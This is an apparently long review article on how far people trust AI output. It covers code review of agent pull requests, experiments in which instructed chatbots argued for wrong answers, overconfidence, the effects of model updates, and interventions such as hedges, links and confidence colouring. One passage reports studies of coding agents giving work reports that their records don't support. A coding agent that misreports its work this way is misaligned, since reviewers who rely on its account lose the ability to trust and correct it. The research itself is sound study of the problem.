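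Most reviewers start out trusting AI-written code less than code written by people. On most projects, a proposed change arrives as a pull request, which another developer examines before merging it into the main code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers how much they initially trust pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% trusted the AI's less, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI's more. Neither programming nor reviewing experience made a significant difference.

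Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the kind of fault. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had agents write their own versions of standard software utilities, then tested these and the human-written originals with random input. The agents' programs failed less often. This test is good at exposing crashes, but a program that never crashes can still do the wrong job or leak a password. The agents also worked under a programmer who followed good practice, which may not be true of the average pull request.

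Researchers still have little data on how many faults reviewers miss in agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' calibration, fatigue and tendency to defer to AI as future work. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. Those figures suggest that more faults are getting through, but the cause could be worse reviewing, larger changes or worse code.

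Tests of AI reviewers provide indirect evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed, then checked whether AI reviewers would have caught them in the original pull requests. In its top five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. Any review done before the merge had missed the second group, so an AI reviewer could have caught many bugs that people let through. The test excludes bugs that nobody found, so it can't show what share of all bugs people or AI reviewers miss. AI reviewers were also less effective on large, varied changes, where people most need help, and misleading descriptions of changes sometimes caused errors in their reviews.

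When there is too much code to read, human reviewers also rely on the agent's own account of what it changed and which checks it ran. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which the records of the work don't support that account. It also recounts an earlier experiment in which a participant relied on a code comment describing behaviour the code didn't have. *SWE-chat* found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, that they stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, and that users usually discovered errors only by inspecting the results.

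Working with agents may also leave people less able to check the results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had some participants build part of a website with an agent that wrote the code, while others used a chatbot that made them write it themselves. The agent's users did better on the first task but understood their code less well. They had no advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent, but they still preferred using one.

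## Does experience with chatbots make people better judges?

The developers in METR's first trial didn't learn from experience that AI was slowing them down. Chatbot users have a similar problem, because they often never find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, released in November 2026, Jones, Wong and colleagues describe four experiments on whether people can learn how reliable a chatbot is without ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after deciding. They published their hypotheses before analysing the data.

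### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that participants got about half of them right, which is no better than guessing.

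They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

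People who are unsure of an answer may switch whatever the adviser says. The researchers therefore compared the results with a chance baseline:

$$\text{switches expected by chance}=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the person's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1. The baseline is how often the person would switch by chance, and it falls from 50% with no confidence to 0% with complete certainty. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one that the participant was very unsure about, so the baseline was about 40%. In Experiment 3, it was the question that the participant was most confident about among those they had answered correctly. Confidence in that answer averaged 95%, so the baseline was about 3%.

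| Share who switched on the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The adviser's record made a difference only when people received feedback. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, not a significant difference). Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because its 420 participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, while Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

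Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but people who got feedback again followed the reliable source more often (25% compared with 6%). They may have been learning how often the source was right, without building rapport with it.

In Experiment 3, the adviser's answer to the fifth question was always wrong, so the 67% gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of because an adviser with a perfect record disagreed. Given that record, this was reasonable. Feedback had taught them how reliable the adviser was in general, but that didn't help them recognise its first error.

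### Noticing errors without blaming the adviser

People without feedback did resist many of the wrong answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser contradicted them, it changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had resisted an always-wrong adviser were no more wary of it by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who discovered an irrelevant citation also didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions.

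The experiments also gave participants less information about an adviser's accuracy than people often have in ordinary life. Each participant had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two. An always-right adviser and an always-wrong one therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so the two looked equally good when judged against the participant's own beliefs. The researchers chose this design because earlier studies had found that people can learn about a human adviser from how often the adviser agrees with them. Someone whose confident beliefs are mostly correct could learn about a chatbot in the same way. The results without feedback apply best to people who ask about things they don't know.

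### Does trust only go down?

Most people followed the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. By the fifth, it persuaded 90% if its advice had always been right, which is not a significant rise, and 55% if it had been right half the time. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

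Some of their other results suggest that trust can grow. The first and fifth conversations in Experiment 4 aren't quite comparable, because the adviser was right more often in the first, and correct answers were easier to argue for. When the researchers compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised the figure from 74% to 90%, though the evidence for this rise is modest. In Experiment 3, people followed the always-right adviser much more often with feedback (67%) than without it (38%), so learning that it had been right seems to have made them rely on it more. The safer conclusion is that trust starts so high that it has more room to fall than to rise.

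Experiment 4 also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for a particular answer. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. These figures include conversations where the adviser had agreed with them from the start. On the fifth question, a perfect record raised the share who switched from 55% to 90% for GPT-5. For the humans, the share rose from 45% to 51%, but this increase was not significant.

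The human advisers may have gained little from being right because they couldn't explain why. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. They had no special knowledge of the questions, so the experiment can't show that people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a lawyer.

Other limits affect how far these results apply to ordinary use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned no money for correct answers. In the first three experiments, they were all students at one American university, and only these students were tested without feedback. The models are no longer current, and the researchers had told them to persuade. A chatbot that makes a mistake without such instructions may defend it less skilfully, or correct it when challenged.

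### Why everyday use may teach little

Feedback in the experiments was immediate and certain, but Jones and colleagues point out that in everyday life it is often neither. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice on the covering letter. Some questions about history, politics or relationships are never settled. Even the grant applicant in the first section may never find out whether the chatbot was right. If it says that applications close on Friday and the applicant submits on Thursday, the application is on time whether the real deadline was Friday or the following Monday.

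The errors that people do discover can also give a misleading picture. Suppose that a user counts every answer as right unless it turns out to be wrong. The chatbot will then seem to have an accuracy of

$$\text{apparent accuracy}=1-(1-a)\,d$$

where $a$ is its real accuracy and $d$ is the share of its errors that the user discovers. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user discovers one error in ten, it will seem to be right 99% of the time. This remains true after 50 answers or 5,000. More use makes the user surer of the 99%, but brings it no closer to 90%. If newer models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are harder to spot, $d$ will fall as $a$ rises, and people will still overestimate the model.

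So heavy users may trust chatbots more than other people do without judging them any better. Some may also have trusted chatbots before they started using them.

### Misjudging oneself and misjudging the model

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate their own scores as well as the AI's. In the first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per problem. In the second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates of one's own score.

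| Score out of 20 | Actual | Estimated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, own score with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 1, ChatGPT on its own | 13.7 | 17.7 | 4.1 |
| Study 2, own score with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, own score without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Participants overestimated their own score and ChatGPT's by similar amounts. On average, they thought they had done about 1.2 points worse than ChatGPT would have done alone, when they had done 0.7 points worse. So they weren't judging ChatGPT correctly and overestimating only themselves, as they might have if they had imagined catching many of its mistakes.

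In the only direct comparison, people with AI scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. The title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* therefore claims too much. The error may come partly from the problems, which could look easier than they are. People with AI were also no better or worse at telling which of their answers were right, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.61 without AI. A later commentary, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), argues that AI separates how well people perform from how well they think they perform, but the second study offers little support for the idea that AI makes self-assessment worse.

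In the first study, working through the problems seems to have made people's view of ChatGPT less accurate. Beforehand, they expected it to solve 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own. Afterwards, their estimate rose to 17.7, further from the true 13.7. The estimates vary too much to all lie between 0 and 20, so these averages must include some impossible answers above 20. But the estimate also rose, from about 16.4 to 17.8, in the two subgroups whose figures look sound (81 people). Participants received no feedback on their answers, and they may have mistaken fluent explanations for correct ones.

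People who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so reported understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues measured this understanding with a questionnaire, and people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI. The result is therefore weak evidence that knowing about AI makes people worse judges, and no evidence that it makes them better.

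Enjoying effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, seems to help more. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored higher on it were harder to persuade. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no difference, as Steyvers and colleagues had also found. Shaw and Nave report that people with a lower need for cognition followed the chatbot's wrong answers more.

### What regular users say

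Experience could still help if people encountered enough errors and drew the right lesson from them. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. About half (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the large losses happened during the survey, when people saw an example.

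Ryser and colleagues conclude that people respond to hallucinations by adjusting their trust to the situation. But many of the adjustments they describe are changes in reliance. One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Higher stakes give people more reason to check an answer, but they don't make it less likely to be correct. The survey also didn't measure the answers' accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone's trust had become better calibrated.

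People's reports of their own checking may also be unreliable. In the survey, 38% said they always verified the model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. But some of those who said they always verified it also admitted to using the model's summaries uncritically.

More technical users have similar habits. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognised hallucinations. Just over half of the useful comments described judging the answer by how it looked, for example whether it seemed illogical, too general or too long. The rest described checking the answer, but nearly a third of those described going back to the same model, for instance to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Several students believed that the model looks up answers in a database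 and invents something when it finds none. Someone who believes this might expect errors only on obscure subjects, and so trust any answer about a familiar one.

### Do frequent users judge better?

Most studies of frequent users measure how much they trust chatbots. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while those who said they had a better understanding of language models trusted it less. *Engagement Intensity as a Learner-Modeling Signal for Adaptive AI Ethics Instruction* (2026) found that heavier users worried less about AI's effect on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.35. According to the article, this could reflect justified confidence or being less alert to the models' failures. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to test how well the students judged actual answers.

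Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, compared confidence with accuracy while use was growing. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, as daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, but people's confidence in their answers was 35 percentage points higher. This suggests that a group can be very overconfident even when nearly everyone in it uses AI daily.

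The study can't show whether the gap grew or shrank as people gained experience. Each wave had between 21 and 36 participants, some people joined or left between waves, and there was no comparison group. The accuracy figures may also come from different waves. Those for the three easier problems (95.2%, 81.0% and 66.7%) match 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, the size of the first wave. The figure for the hardest problem, 47.8%, matches 11 out of 23, the size of the last wave. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether the answer was correct, so the confidence and accuracy figures may describe different people.

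*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested beliefs about AI's usefulness rather than its accuracy. On easy tasks such as adding 27 and 56, people said they would use AI 20% of the time, but people given the choice used it 38% of the time, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Using AI didn't make people's beliefs about its benefits more accurate, but it did make them use it more afterwards.

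There is better evidence that practice improves results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that experienced users got better results. They may write clearer requests or have learned which tasks to give it. But recognising a bad answer is a different skill from getting a good one. According to Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, when people had Claude make something such as a document or an app, they gave it more direction than in other conversations, for example by clarifying their goal 14.7 percentage points more often. But they checked facts 3.7 points less often and questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 points less often. Some may have tested the finished product elsewhere, which the conversations wouldn't show.

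### When the model changes

Even someone who has learned exactly when to trust a chatbot may have to start again when the company updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a condition for an update that doesn't upset what users have learned. For every input $x$,

$$m(x)\ \text{and}\ A(x,h_1(x))\ \Rightarrow\ A(x,h_2(x))$$

Here $m(x)$ means the user trusts the system on $x$, $h_1(x)$ is the old version's answer, $h_2(x)$ is the new version's, and $A$ means the answer is right. In words, the new version must be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it.

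A more accurate model can fail this condition. Suppose the old version could answer 80 out of 100 kinds of question, and a user had learned to trust it on 60 of those and check its answers to the rest. The new version can answer 90 kinds, but fails on five of the 60. The user now accepts wrong answers to five kinds of question, where before they accepted none. They also waste time checking answers that have become reliable. GPT-6.2 Sol improved overall but got worse at software questions, so its users could have accepted wrong answers in this way.

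Users may not notice such a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and describes a wider tendency to assume that updates are improvements. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions users who noticed unannounced changes in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and users who complained when updates changed how the companion chatbot Replika talked. But a slightly higher error rate on one subject is harder to notice than a change in manner.

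The signs that give away an error can also change between models. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 backed down 119 times, and in all but one of those cases it had been arguing for a wrong answer. A user could have learned to test its answers by challenging them. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 backed down most often, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still backed down in 4.6% of the conversations where it was defending a wrong answer. A user who relied on this test would have found GPT-5's wrong answers more convincing than they should have.

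Learning a new model's accuracy from scratch takes a long time. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user who learns whether 100 of its answers were correct can estimate its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. At two such answers a week, that takes almost a year, and by then the company may well have replaced the model.

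## What brings people's trust closer to accuracy?

If a chatbot began every answer with "I may be wrong", people would probably accept fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its correct ones. Researchers who measured only overreliance would call the warning a success. A fairer test is whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting as many more correct ones. Suppose that a change to a chatbot lowers the share of wrong answers people accept by $\Delta w$ and the share of correct answers they accept by $\Delta r$. People then judge more answers correctly only if

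$$(1-a)\,\Delta w>a\,\Delta r$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. Say the warning lowers both shares by ten points. If the model is right half the time, then out of 100 answers people reject five more wrong ones and five more correct ones, and gain nothing. If it is right 90% of the time, they reject one more wrong answer and nine more correct ones. The formula treats both errors as equally harmful, so a warning that fails it may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer could cost a life.

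### Hedges, disclaimers and links

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

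*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants answered each problem, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw advice with a reminder to verify the information, advice with highlights on words the model had given a low probability, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

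In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

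The table shows how many answers people accepted without and with each change. The last column uses the formula to give the model accuracy at which the change would lead to more correct judgments if people responded in the same way.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Helps if accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, "I'm not sure, but" | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | Below 74% |
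| Medical questions, "It's not clear, but" | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | Below 57% |
| Logic problems, disclaimer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | Any |
| Logic problems, highlighting | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | Below 56% |
| Logic problems, answer not stated | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | Below 70% |
| Factual questions, links | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | Any |
| Factual questions, explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | Above 29% |

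For the logic problems, the figures cover only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, so accuracy means the share of that advice that was right.

The highlighting, the unstated answer and both kinds of hedge made people accept fewer correct answers, and all four would do more harm than good with a model that is right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's definite answers were right more often than that, even on the hard factual questions described earlier. Only the disclaimer and the links improved both figures.

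The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues also had people guess how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and scored that task with three definitions of reliance. Of the 12 comparisons with plain advice across both tasks, only the disclaimer on the logic problems significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and one result in 12 could easily be chance. On the jar task, leaving out the final sum reduced the share of good advice that moved people's guesses from 91% to 67%, and the share of bad advice from 85% to 57%. Bo and colleagues conclude that changes of this kind reduce overreliance but generally don't make reliance more appropriate. On the logic problems, people's confidence also rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one.

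The hedges on the medical answers appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people check. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't look anything up, so hedges could help them only by being more common on wrong answers, as they were when the wording matched the model's confidence.

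Overall, the "I'm not sure" group got 73% of the medical questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. But people who had no AI got 74% right, and nearly all of them searched the web. By the same arithmetic as in the table, the unhedged AI would have had to be right about 75% of the time for its users to do as well as people without AI. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

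Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, so they seem to hear "pretty sure" as a sign of doubt.

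### Links, explanations and contradictions

Links helped more in Kim and colleagues' experiment than Li and Aral's would suggest, but they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants also opened a link for 26% of the answers that had them, far more often than Google users open the links in AI summaries. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 24% of the time if they hadn't opened a link and 37% if they had, so those who opened one still answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time.

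Explanations increase overreliance, as Kim and colleagues warn, but they raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5, so people judged more answers correctly with explanations than without. When people had both an explanation and links, they accepted 80% of the correct answers and 77% of the wrong ones. At those rates, providing both is better than providing only links if the model is right more than 57% of the time.

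Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could explain part of this gap. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers people would reject because of one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but this will catch fewer errors if newer models contradict themselves less often when they're wrong.

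### Colour-coded confidence

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 people choose between pairs of cars, where the better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool that ran GPT-3.5. On four routine pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long.

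For the fifth pair of cars, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong figure searched for it again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

In a second experiment, 120 people all used AI search, this time with GPT-3. One group saw no colours. Another saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On a pair that the model usually got wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. The colours improved accuracy on that pair without reducing it on the routine pairs, where it was about the same in all three groups.

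However, the researchers had made the colours unusually reliable. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so correct numbers had high probabilities, the wrong number tended to have a low one, and anyone who asked again could get the right figure. Even so, only 15 of the 31 people whose first query covered the whole comparison asked a useful second question. The published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), dates the work with GPT-3.5 to spring 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current search tools.

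Highlighting improbable words did much worse on Bo and colleagues' logic problems, where it lowered acceptance of correct advice almost as much as acceptance of wrong advice. A low probability for a car's cargo space suggests that the figure is doubtful, but a low-probability word in an argument may only mean that the model could have phrased the next step in several ways.

### Should models report their own uncertainty?

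Yona and colleagues argue that models should express doubt in words that match their internal uncertainty about each answer, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They consider this achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas eliminating errors would require the model to separate all its true answers from its false ones. Expressing doubt would also let the model offer an uncertain answer that may be useful instead of declining to reply.

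A model's stated confidence helps users only to the extent that it matches the model's accuracy. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated how many conjectures it could settle, and a mathematician who believed its forecasts would have been badly misled even if the model was faithfully reporting its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues accept that errors made with full confidence would remain, and that only more knowledge can remove them.

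Relabelling the scores can correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination, which leads to false alarms. If a model flags a share $s$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are on wrong answers}=\frac{(1-a)\,s}{(1-a)\,s+a\,f}$$

An imperfect signal of error is much more useful for deciding which answers to check than for deciding which to believe. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and flags 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. That gives an AUC of 0.75, which is typical for factual questions. Out of 100 answers, it flags seven wrong ones and 18 right ones, so only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong. Someone who rejected every flagged answer would lose 18 right answers to avoid seven wrong ones. Someone who looked up the flagged answers instead would find seven of the ten errors by checking a quarter of the answers.

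### Getting people to check

In *Chat but Verify*, the 2026 Penn State experiment on conversational chatbots mentioned earlier, Liao and Sundar tested ways to encourage users to check chatbots' answers. McVerry reports that the 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People were more likely to believe these claims when the chatbot was highly conversational.

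Some participants had no way to verify the reply. Others saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, had a button they could press to check it, or had to press the button before they could continue. Nearly half of the people who had a choice checked the reply. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button, so the icon alone didn't lower it. A warning was more effective in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues described earlier.

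Every reply in Liao and Sundar's study was false, so a button that also made people doubt true health advice would have looked just as successful. People who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical from the start. The share who checked was also far higher than the rate at which people open links in everyday use, perhaps because participants thought they were supposed to test the assistant.

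### What each method needs

Colour-coding, faithful uncertainty and hedges matched to the model's confidence work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. They take users little effort, but they don't flag errors that the model makes with full confidence. Poelitz and colleagues found that hedges didn't improve people's decisions when the model's uncertainty was barely related to its errors.

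Disclaimers and verification buttons can work without such a signal from the model, but only if users are willing to check. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, and about half of the car buyers who saw a red number didn't follow it up. Paying people for accurate answers seems to make them somewhat more careful, but chatbot users are rarely paid directly for accuracy.

To check an answer, users also need a second source that doesn't repeat the model's mistake, such as a linked page, a search engine or ground-truth feedback. The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested are a weak substitute, because a model writes both sides and may get the same facts wrong in each. Colour-coding worked well for the car buyers partly because the researchers supplied a correct second answer and an informative warning.

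Apart from a reader's own knowledge, checking a second source is the most dependable way to expose an error that the model makes confidently and consistently, but it takes time. The car buyers averaged 3.4 minutes per choice with a search engine and 1.6 minutes with AI, and on the routine pairs they were no more often correct with the search engine.
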